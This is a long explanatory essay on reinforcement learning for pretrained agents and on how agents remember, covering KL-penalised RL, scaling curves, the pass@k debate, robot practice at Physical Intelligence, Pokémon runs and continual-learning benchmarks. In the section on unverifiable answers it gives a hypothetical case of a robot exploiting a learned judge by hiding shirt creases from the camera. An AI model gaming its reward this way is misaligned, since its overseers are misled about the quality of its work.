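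Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, raised a broader doubt in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). It was language models that learned to reason, even though researchers had expected models that predict the next frame to learn at least as much as models that predict the next word, since video contains so much more information about the world. Levine argues that text contains the results of people's perception and thinking, which a language model can pick up by copying the text. Video shows only what happened, so a video model would have to do that thinking for itself.

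A few months later, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), which looks like a counterexample but isn't evidence that video without language would be enough, the claim Levine disputes. They gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it could often outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns or draw a path through a maze without specific training for these tasks. It did much better than its predecessor, which suggests that such abilities grow as video models improve. But Veo 3 learned from video paired with text, and the service also uses a language model to rewrite instructions. The video model must have contributed something, because the researchers found that a language model alone could not reliably solve some of the visual tasks, including the mazes.

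The agent experiments give clearer evidence about motion. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from video without any text. Researchers then trained a small classifier on top of it to predict what a cook would do one second later, and its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time. The best earlier system, which used a language model with eight times as many parameters, reached 27.6%. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. Dreamer 4's world model was also a better starting point for behaviour cloning than Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the world model had already trained on Minecraft.

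There is no comparable evidence that predicting video teaches an agent to decide what to do. Cosmos 3 uses one set of weights for understanding and reasoning in text and another for generating video and actions. People gave Dreamer 4 its list of sub-tasks and V-JEPA 2 its intermediate pictures, and GameWAM followed written instructions. So far, these results fit Levine's view fairly well. These systems have learned from video how a scene is likely to change over the next few seconds, while the longer plan has come from people or from models trained on human writing.

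## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained agent

OpenAI's Minecraft agent learned to play by copying people, and after reinforcement learning it made an iron pickaxe more often than people did. Copying alone would probably not have taken it that far. In *π∗0.6*, a Physical Intelligence study, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy trained by behaviour cloning can at best match its demonstrations, and that its small errors compound. People also tend to work slowly when they steer a robot arm remotely, so more of their recordings won't make the robot faster.

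RL can get past this limit because the reward depends on the result. If a robot happens to fold a shirt in 60 seconds when its teachers took 90, training can make that way of folding more likely.

### Reward minus drift

RL can also destroy what pretraining taught, as it did when OpenAI's agent lost its later Minecraft skills while practising the early ones. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

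J(π) = E[r] − β × Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here E[r] is the average reward under the new policy π, and π_ref is the pretrained policy. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for differing from π_ref.

Suppose a pretrained robot picks up an egg with a firm grip 90% of the time and a light grip 10% of the time. The light grip earns a reward of 1, and the firm grip breaks the egg and earns 0. With β = 0.5, leaving the policy alone scores 0.10. Always using the light grip earns the full reward, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, so the score is 1 − 1.15 = −0.15. The best policy lies in between, and a formula gives it exactly:

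π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

The light grip gets a weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and the firm grip keeps its weight of 0.9, so the robot should grip lightly 45% of the time. This policy scores 0.25. The table shows the results for other values of β and for a robot that almost never grips lightly at first.

| β | Light grip, starting from 10% | Light grip, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
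| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

RL under this objective multiplies the probabilities that the pretrained policy assigns, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. The right-hand column is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that training knows the reward for every action. A robot that grips lightly only once in a million attempts will probably never try it during training, so it won't learn that a light grip works.

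*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty, as did several earlier large training runs, and relies on limiting how much each update can change the policy.

### Learning from scratch in XLand

In DeepMind's 2021 XLand project, agents learned by RL from random weights, without demonstrations. Software generated the simulated 3D worlds they trained in and the simple games they played there, such as bringing two objects together or hiding from an opponent. The training system kept choosing games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. After about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, the agents could make progress at hand-written games that had been kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

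Its successor AdA, in 2023, had to adapt within a few attempts. A task might have a hidden rule, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, and the agent could try the same task several times. Training rewarded the total over all the attempts, so using an early attempt to find the rule could raise the total by improving later ones. AdA's weights stayed fixed during a test, and it carried what it had learned from one attempt to the next in its transformer's memory. On held-out tasks it adapted about as quickly as people did.

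These agents show that RL can produce abilities that nobody demonstrated, given enough varied tasks and an automatic reward for each. But the held-out tasks used the same kind of world, the same body and the same simple objects as in training. There is no comparable generator of tasks and rewards for real objects such as egg cartons and espresso machines.

### Espresso, shirts and cardboard boxes

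Physical Intelligence applied RL to a vision-language-action model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A robot with two arms attempts a task, and people judge whether it succeeded. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain before success, which makes it possible to judge each movement as well as the whole attempt. If the value V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, the advantage of the next N steps is

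A = −N + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t).

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot instead fumbles the coffee during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −40.

Amin and colleagues add a line of text to the model's input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and train it by imitation on both good and bad movements. They do this instead of directly raising the probability of movements with a high advantage because the model produces movements by gradually refining random noise, and the probability of the result is hard to compute. If a person takes over to correct a mistake, the correction is also labeled positive. When the robot is operating, the software always supplies the positive label. *Multi-Game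 Decision Transformers* did something similar with game scores.

Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput, the number of successes per hour, at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. The varied laundry test measured performance on button-up shirts. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the shirts. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

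Two other training methods, given the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts, achieved far lower throughput, which suggests that the extra data from practice does not alone explain the improvement. In a stricter test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, which the fine-tuned model often got wrong. After 1,200 practice attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Assembling boxes was harder. Throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, and in each round people stepped in to correct 360 of the 960 attempts.

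Each of these policies practised a single task, so RL turned a generalist into several good specialists. Whether practice at making coffee also improves a robot's folding is a separate question, and that kind of transfer is cheaper to study in games.

### From one puzzle to 34 games

In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on one game and tested them on 34. The training game was 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid and equal tiles merge. The researchers saved 1,024 positions. From each position, they tried each of the four moves four times, letting the untrained model play on until ten moves had passed. This took at most about 164,000 moves in total.

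In one position, sliding left and sliding right both earned 24 points immediately. Ten moves later, the average gain was 67 points after sliding left and 144 after sliding right. The researchers rescaled the gains in each position so that the best move earned a reward of 1 and the worst earned 0, then trained the model with the drift penalty. Comparing moves from the same position removes a common problem in RL, where a good move can be penalized because a blunder followed it.

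The table shows average progress towards the goals of 170 tasks in the 34 games, which include 2048 itself.

| Model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 11.3% | 40.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 28.8% | 41.8% |

Novice human players reached 64.1%. The models' task completion rates were much lower than these figures. The largest model completed 10.0% of tasks before training and 18.4% after.

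After training on the sliding-tile game 2048, the 4-billion-parameter model's progress in running games rose from 8.2% to 49.7%. Before training, it had done worse in these games than a model half its size, which reached 28.4%. This suggests that training fixed a basic failure rather than teaching the model how to play running games. Invalid commands earned no reward, so the model may have learned to issue commands in the right format. It may also have learned to try something else when a move has no effect, which Yang and colleagues show the trained model doing in 2048. Training the smallest model on Tetris instead also raised its progress in every category of game, as expected if training fixed a general problem. Rewarding a model only for valid and varied commands would test this explanation.

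Even if this explanation is right, the habits still carried over to unfamiliar games, and a general agent needs them. But this is weaker transfer than in Liu and colleagues' generated games, where an agent learned to shoot in one game and shot things in another.

### Where more practice stops helping

Researchers know much less about how RL scales than about how pretraining does. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on the question, mostly training a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The share of held-out problems it solved, R, followed the curve

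R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the computing power spent on RL and R_0 the starting score. A is a ceiling that the score approaches but never passes, C_mid is the amount that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, with R_0 = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the model solves 40% of problems after 2,000 hours, 47% after 4,000, 52% after 8,000 and 56% after 16,000. The last doubling takes four times as many additional hours as the first and adds about half as much. Continuing to 100,000 hours adds less than four percentage points.

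The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the score at 100,000. The ceiling also depends on the training setup. Calculating the model's final layer with more numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% with one version of the method, and longer reasoning and larger training batches raised it too. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. So gains from RL alone level off, but a developer can improve performance further by also enlarging the model.

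These curves describe new problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such curves predicted later training well for some training-data mixtures and subjects but poorly for others.

There is less evidence outside language models. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found very few systematic studies, and those cover selected environments. One encouraging case is offline actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions, another evaluates them, and both learn from fixed recordings. A DeepMind team led by Jost Tobias Springenberg reported in 2024 that this method improved with model size much as supervised learning does. Across 132 control tasks, it could outperform behaviour cloning when the recordings mixed skilled and unskilled behaviour.

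### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL gives a model very little to learn from for the computing power it uses. He sets out the calculation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a language model finds out after every token whether its prediction was right, and by late in training each token still carries about 3 bits of new information (a fair coin toss carries one bit). In RL on tasks that end in success or failure, the model finds out one thing, at the end. If it succeeds with probability p, the outcome carries

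H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%, so polishing a skill that already works is the least informative kind of practice. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for long software tasks, yields at most a millionth of a bit.

Ord guesses that RL has worked so well by deepening a model's skill at the tasks it practises, and that it adds little breadth. That would be a problem for a generalist agent. Cheng and colleagues found some support for Ord's guess when they trained two language models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

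Ord notes that he calculated a maximum, and that a model may learn much less from pretraining. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a plan worked helps more than knowing the exact wording of an online comment. The one-bit limit applies only to success-or-failure feedback. Physical Intelligence's robot also learns from how long each attempt took, and Yang and colleagues' model gets a graded reward for a single move instead of waiting for the game to end.

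A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from letting a model think for 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) traces the estimate to a chart from OpenAI. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the score rose about half as fast with RL, matching the gain would take 100², or 10,000, times as much RL compute. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. It adds that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one.

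The low information content of RL doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount, the curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic chart but stay just as steep. It flattens only if the model learns less from each unit of computing power as training goes on. This may well happen as attempts get longer, which they must if agents are to practise work that lasts for days.

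### New abilities or better odds?

The most disputed question about RL is whether it can teach a pretrained model anything it couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They averaged this probability, called pass@k, over many problems.

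Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

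Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the pretrained models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the pretrained version led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind the pretrained model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems in another test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so it wasn't just guessing. They concluded that current RL methods make existing reasoning more likely but add nothing fundamentally new, whereas copying a stronger model can add new reasoning.

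ProRL, another 2025 project, trained for much longer and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model developed solution strategies beyond those it started with after about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of tasks.

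Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that both sides reported real effects. In most of their tests, especially in mathematics, RL raised the score on the first attempt but lowered it after 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% after 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

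They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL followed a strategy that appeared in none of the pretrained model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the pretrained model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself raise or lower its score after many attempts.

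Reinforcement learning can make an agent far more successful at a task even if it only makes the agent more likely to choose actions it could already take. Collecting a log in Minecraft, for example, takes 60 attacks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would practically never collect one. If training raises that chance to 95%, the agent succeeds 4.6% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 55% of the time.

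XLand and the early Atari agents also show that RL isn't limited to what a pretrained model learned from people, since those agents started without one. They had dense rewards or carefully chosen tasks, and a great deal of practice. With pretrained agents, RL has raised performance above the demonstrations in Minecraft and laundry folding, so the proposal's fourth link holds for those tasks. In each case, the agent could already succeed sometimes or earned reward for partial progress.

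### When nobody can check the answer

In the language-model experiments, a program could check results by comparing answers with the correct ones or by running tests on code. Even these checks can accept a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues' trained model answered 25 hard problems correctly, but for two of them, none of its correct answers had valid reasoning behind it. Rewarding the final answer would have reinforced the bad reasoning too.

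No such program exists to judge a folded shirt. At Physical Intelligence, people rated several aspects of each attempt's quality, and software combined the ratings to mark the attempt as a success or failure. People also put the objects back for the next attempt. Two rounds of box assembly took 1,920 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 320 hours of robot time.

One way to need fewer human verdicts is to train a network to predict them. People compare pairs of results, and the network learns to give each result a score r so that

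P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points higher, for example, people would prefer it about 88% of the time. The score can then serve as the reward for any number of further attempts. Yang and colleagues mention a related shortcut used by an earlier system, DigiRL, which learned to operate devices with a vision-language model as the judge.

A learned judge makes errors, and RL tends to exploit them. If the judge overrates shirts whose crumpled side faces away from the camera, the robot will get a higher reward for hiding the creases than for removing them. The drift penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, but it also limits how far the robot can improve on them. A person can check for hidden creases by picking up the shirt, but it may take years to find out whether a month-long research project was any good, and the agent can't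 practise such a project thousands of times in the meantime.

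## How agents remember, and what memory has changed

An agent that gets only one try at a month-long project has to learn during that try, which takes memory. Much shorter tasks need memory too. Suppose a robot watches someone put a cup in one of four identical drawers and then has to fetch it. A policy that uses only the current camera image can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time. In a similar example from *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a robot can't tell from an image of a cube in its final position whether someone lifted the cube there or pushed it.

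Such a robot needs a policy π(a_t | o_t, m_t), which chooses an action a_t based on the current observation o_t and a memory m_t. For the cup, m_t has to hold only two bits to identify one drawer of four. The hard part is picking those two bits out of everything the robot saw, possibly before it knows anyone will want the cup.

An agent can keep its experience in four places.

| Place | What goes in | How the agent uses it later | Cost | Typical failure |
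|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Recent tokens, unchanged | The network can look back at all of them for each new token | Grows with every token kept | Old tokens drop out, or the network makes poor use of them |
| Recurrent state | A running summary of fixed size | The network reads the summary at every step | The same at every step | New material overwrites old |
| External memory | Notes, images or records in a file or database | Software finds relevant entries and copies them into the context window | Cheap storage, plus the work of writing and searching | Notes are wrong, out of date or never found |
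| Weights | Adjustments from further training | The changed network simply acts differently | Training, then new tests of the model | Training erases older skills |

### A working day in tokens

The context window loses nothing until it is full, so it matters how soon that happens. Google's *Media resolution*, a page for developers, gives a default of 70 tokens per video frame for the Gemini 3 models, and 280 for video with small text. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, according to tbreak (2026). An eight-hour working day has 28,800 seconds, so at the default settings it takes up

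28,800 × 70 = 2,016,000 tokens.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, about half of that. The last row of the table uses the speed of OpenAI's Minecraft agent, which acted 20 times a second.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens in eight hours | Time until the window is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2.0 million | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 | 280 | 8.1 million | 1 hour 2 minutes |
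| 20 | 70 | 40.3 million | 12 minutes |

Even 12 minutes is a great improvement on Gato's three seconds, though the real limits are probably somewhat lower than the calculated ones. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Google's figure of about three hours of video in a million tokens at 66 tokens per frame, but the same arithmetic gives more than four hours. Sound probably accounts for some of the difference.

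Long contexts also take a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Leaving the recording outside the context window and fetching only the relevant parts often takes less computation. In September 2026, Google released a mode that lets Gemini choose which parts of a video to inspect. In one long-video test, this cut the tokens per question from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy went from 87.5% to 88.5%, according to Google's own figures, reported in PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026).

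### Writing notes and finding them again

Used this way, the video file is an external memory. More often, an external memory holds notes that the agent has written, and software runs a loop of writing, indexing, retrieving and inserting them. For example, in one test from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews, in which electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries it leaves unused.

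Suppose that an early question leads the agent to an average headphone price of 4,999, and it works out that the unit must be cents. It writes a note to that effect. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, then produces a vector m for the note, and the software stores both. When a later question asks for the average price of electronics with verified reviews, the embedding model turns the question into a vector q. The software scores every note against it, commonly by cosine similarity:

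score(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a score that depends only on direction and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. In practice, vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let q be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Note | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
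| Electronics prices are in cents | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.94 |
| The column "vrf" marks verified reviews | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Review dates are in text format | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.22 |

If the software retrieves two notes, it copies them into the context window ahead of the question. The agent can then write the right query almost at once. If it needed 12 queries for the early question and needs three for this one, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Mem0, one of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, extracts notes automatically at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant.

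Halfway through the 40 questions, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns. Suppose electronics prices are now in dollars. The old note still scores 0.94, because the score measures whether a note is on the right subject, not whether it is true. An agent that trusts the note will give a price a hundred times too low. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) raises the related problem that coding agents that write down reusable skills must also decide which tasks each skill suits.

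### Memory of a fixed size

A recurrent state removes the need to search. The network updates a fixed-size set of numbers after each input, s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t), and can then discard the input. Each step takes the same amount of computation after eight hours as after one minute. S4, the design that de Freitas named in 2022, works this way.

In *Titans* (2025), the state is itself a small neural network that keeps learning while the model is in use. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to return v when it receives k. Slightly simplified, the update is

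M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) − θ ∇‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖².

The squared error measures how surprising the token is, and its gradient ∇ shows which way to adjust M. The number θ sets how strongly surprise changes M, and α sets how fast old content fades. Suppose M is a single number that multiplies k, with k = 1, M = 2, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. If v is 5, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, so M fades to 1.9 and gains 0.6, ending at 2.5, part of the way to 5. If v is 2, the gradient is zero, so M only fades to 1.9.

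Titans combines this memory with short-window attention, which handles recent detail, and learned vectors that hold knowledge about the task and stay fixed in use. It reportedly works with contexts of more than two million tokens, about the length of the working day at the coarsest setting. But the tests involved text, time series and DNA, not agents. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original work came without code and left several design choices open, which made its results hard to reproduce.

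*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to the whole model. It treats a network and its training procedure as learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own update rate. Its design, Hope, combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks can absorb recent events while slow ones preserve older knowledge. *Nested Learning* reports better continual learning and long-context reasoning, but describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room. If that's right, any fixed-size memory will forget some things, although a better design can improve which ones.

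### Changing the weights

The weights already hold what the agent learned in pretraining, so they are an obvious place to store what it learns later. Learning from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills is called continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts 1989 research showing that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first.

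*Learning on the Job* (2026) also cites the cost of training equipment and of a new safety evaluation after every update. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can't reliably undo a bad update, whereas anyone can delete a bad note. One compromise is to freeze the network and train a small add-on called an adapter. Adapters learn less than the full network would but also forget less, according to *Learning through Discernment* (2026).

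A test for forgetting measures an old skill before and after the agent learns something new. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result of that year that includes such a test. Its agents faced a stream of scenarios and could try each one only once. The system stored the attempts and reused them for training in the background, much as the early Atari networks trained on stored moments of play. On an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later scenarios than learning from experience in the context window did, and it led to less forgetting. The comparison covered only that task, so it doesn't show that weight updates usually work better.

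### A robot that remembers the drawer

The cleanest evidence that memory helps an agent comes from robots. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) added memory to π0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence that normally acts on the current observation alone. The memory stores the last few seconds as video and everything earlier as written notes.

Processing video takes a lot of computation because there are so many image patches to compare. With n patches per frame and K frames, comparing every patch with every other takes about (nK)² operations. Torne and colleagues' encoder compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames. Those layers take about Kn² + nK² operations. For 1,000 patches and 18 frames, that is about 18 million instead of 324 million. The encoder then passes on only its representation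 of the current frame, so the rest of the model receives no more image tokens than it would from a single frame. The video memory covered up to the last 54 seconds.

For longer tasks, the model keeps a short summary of what it has done and rewrites it as it goes. For example, after putting away green, blue and yellow bowls, it needs to note only that three bowls are in the cabinet. This let the robot keep track of tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen.

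Without memory, the robot performed at chance, opening the right one of four drawers 25% of the time and judging correctly whether to add another scoop of coffee 50% of the time. With memory, it did well on both kinds of task. The kitchen tasks required both video memory and the written summary. A robot without video memory could keep wiping the same surface indefinitely, and one without the written summary lost track of the recipe or left doors open. The researchers ran only ten attempts per task, but all versions used the same underlying model, so differences other than memory are unlikely to explain the results.

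A complete record worked much worse than a summary. People who demonstrate a task rarely fail, so "pick up bowl" usually appears only once in each demonstration the robot trains on. A robot that misses the bowl three times builds up a record unlike any in its training data. The summary leaves out the failures, while the video memory keeps recent ones, which can be useful. After training on human corrections, the robot with memory learned to change its grasp height when it missed a chopstick. The version without memory trained on the same corrections but couldn't tell what it had already tried.

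Memory also worked noticeably better when the researchers included it in pretraining than when they added it only in the last stage of training. It still covers only one task at a time, and Torne and colleagues leave memory lasting weeks or months to future work.

### Months of Pokémon

Language models have faced much longer tasks in the Pokémon games. Their weights stayed fixed during play, so they could use what they had learned only if it was in their context window. Each model played through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, manages its context and carries out its actions.

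Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a finished harness, took 406.5 hours. The harness supplied a text map and summarised earlier messages about every 100 actions, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*. Gemini could accept a million tokens, but once its context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This evidence is anecdotal, but Torne and colleagues describe a similar fault in robots, where a policy with memory learns to copy its own past actions.

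Claude's Pokémon harness gave it less help than most, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, so the runs depended more on its own notes. An early version deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had got through, as Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports. The LessWrong post *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how notes both helped and hindered later runs. Claude Opus 4.5 left behind an item it would need, but its notes later led it quickly back. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches, repeatedly writing down wrong conclusions about what they did. Opus 4.6 noted what a certain floor switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it erased the note while tidying its files.

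Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Good notes let it re-solve the last cave's puzzles whenever it had to, but the post credits the win mainly to better vision, since earlier versions couldn't make out the switches. The harness had also changed, and every model had evidently been trained on walkthroughs of the game. The runs help show how notes fail, but they can't show how much memory contributed.

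### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure that contribution. They run each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its memory carried over and once starting afresh on every problem. If r_with and r_without are the average scores and r_max is the highest possible score, then

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The problems come from six fields, including software, disease outbreaks and poker, and each series of problems has regularities that an agent can discover only by working through it. The table shows the average gain, its 95% margin of error and the average cost of a run.

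| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Playbook (ACE) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |
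| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad with Claude and GPT, and for the playbook, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did. Each series also has only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything, and that would be impossible over a year of work.

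The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback revealed them. The researchers also measured the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment, where only older knowledge can help. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing there, so most of its learning was specific to the latest conditions. Claude with its notepad retained the most across changes but was slower to learn anything new.

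*Learning on the Job* reports a more encouraging result for notes. After each task, the system condenses the feedback into short written insights and retrieves them when they are relevant. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of a comparison system that used ordinary retrieval without such learning. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high as the comparison system's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison system never solved.

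*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on more realistic work. It has 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones, and failing one ends the task. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try. An agent that remembered nothing between assignments but passed each one 75% of the time would also complete about 24% of tasks (0.75⁵), so the low completion rate is little evidence about learning. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the effect of memory would require a comparison in which the agent's notes are reset before each task. The choice of harness made a large difference, as it does on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. With the same six models, the average share of assignments passed was 28.2% in one harness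 and 16.8% in another.

### Is missing continual learning the main obstacle?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his own work and found it hard to get humanlike labour out of them. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that this difficulty, more than stodgy management, holds large companies back from using the models. He called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but improves with every correction, while a model with fixed weights starts each session with the same abilities.

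Patel sharpened the argument that December, in a post mirrored as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use particular software, such as Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He expected gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps five to ten years away.

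In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the June essay that he was less sceptical about many of these points. The most practical reply is that an agent may not need new weights if it has a long context and good notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* takes this approach, using memory to absorb feedback and refine strategies while the model stays the same. An agent that starts with most of the skills it needs also has much less to learn on the job, which weakens Patel's dilemma.

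The measurements support Patel on how much is missing. A gain of 25% on a few dozen related problems is far less than what an employee learns in a year on the job. They give more support to the reply on method, since most of the learning that researchers have measured in language-model agents came from context and notes. But Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates, which did better in the one direct comparison, by Fallah and colleagues. Notes also work better for facts, such as which drawer holds the cups, than for physical skills, such as how tightly to hold an egg.

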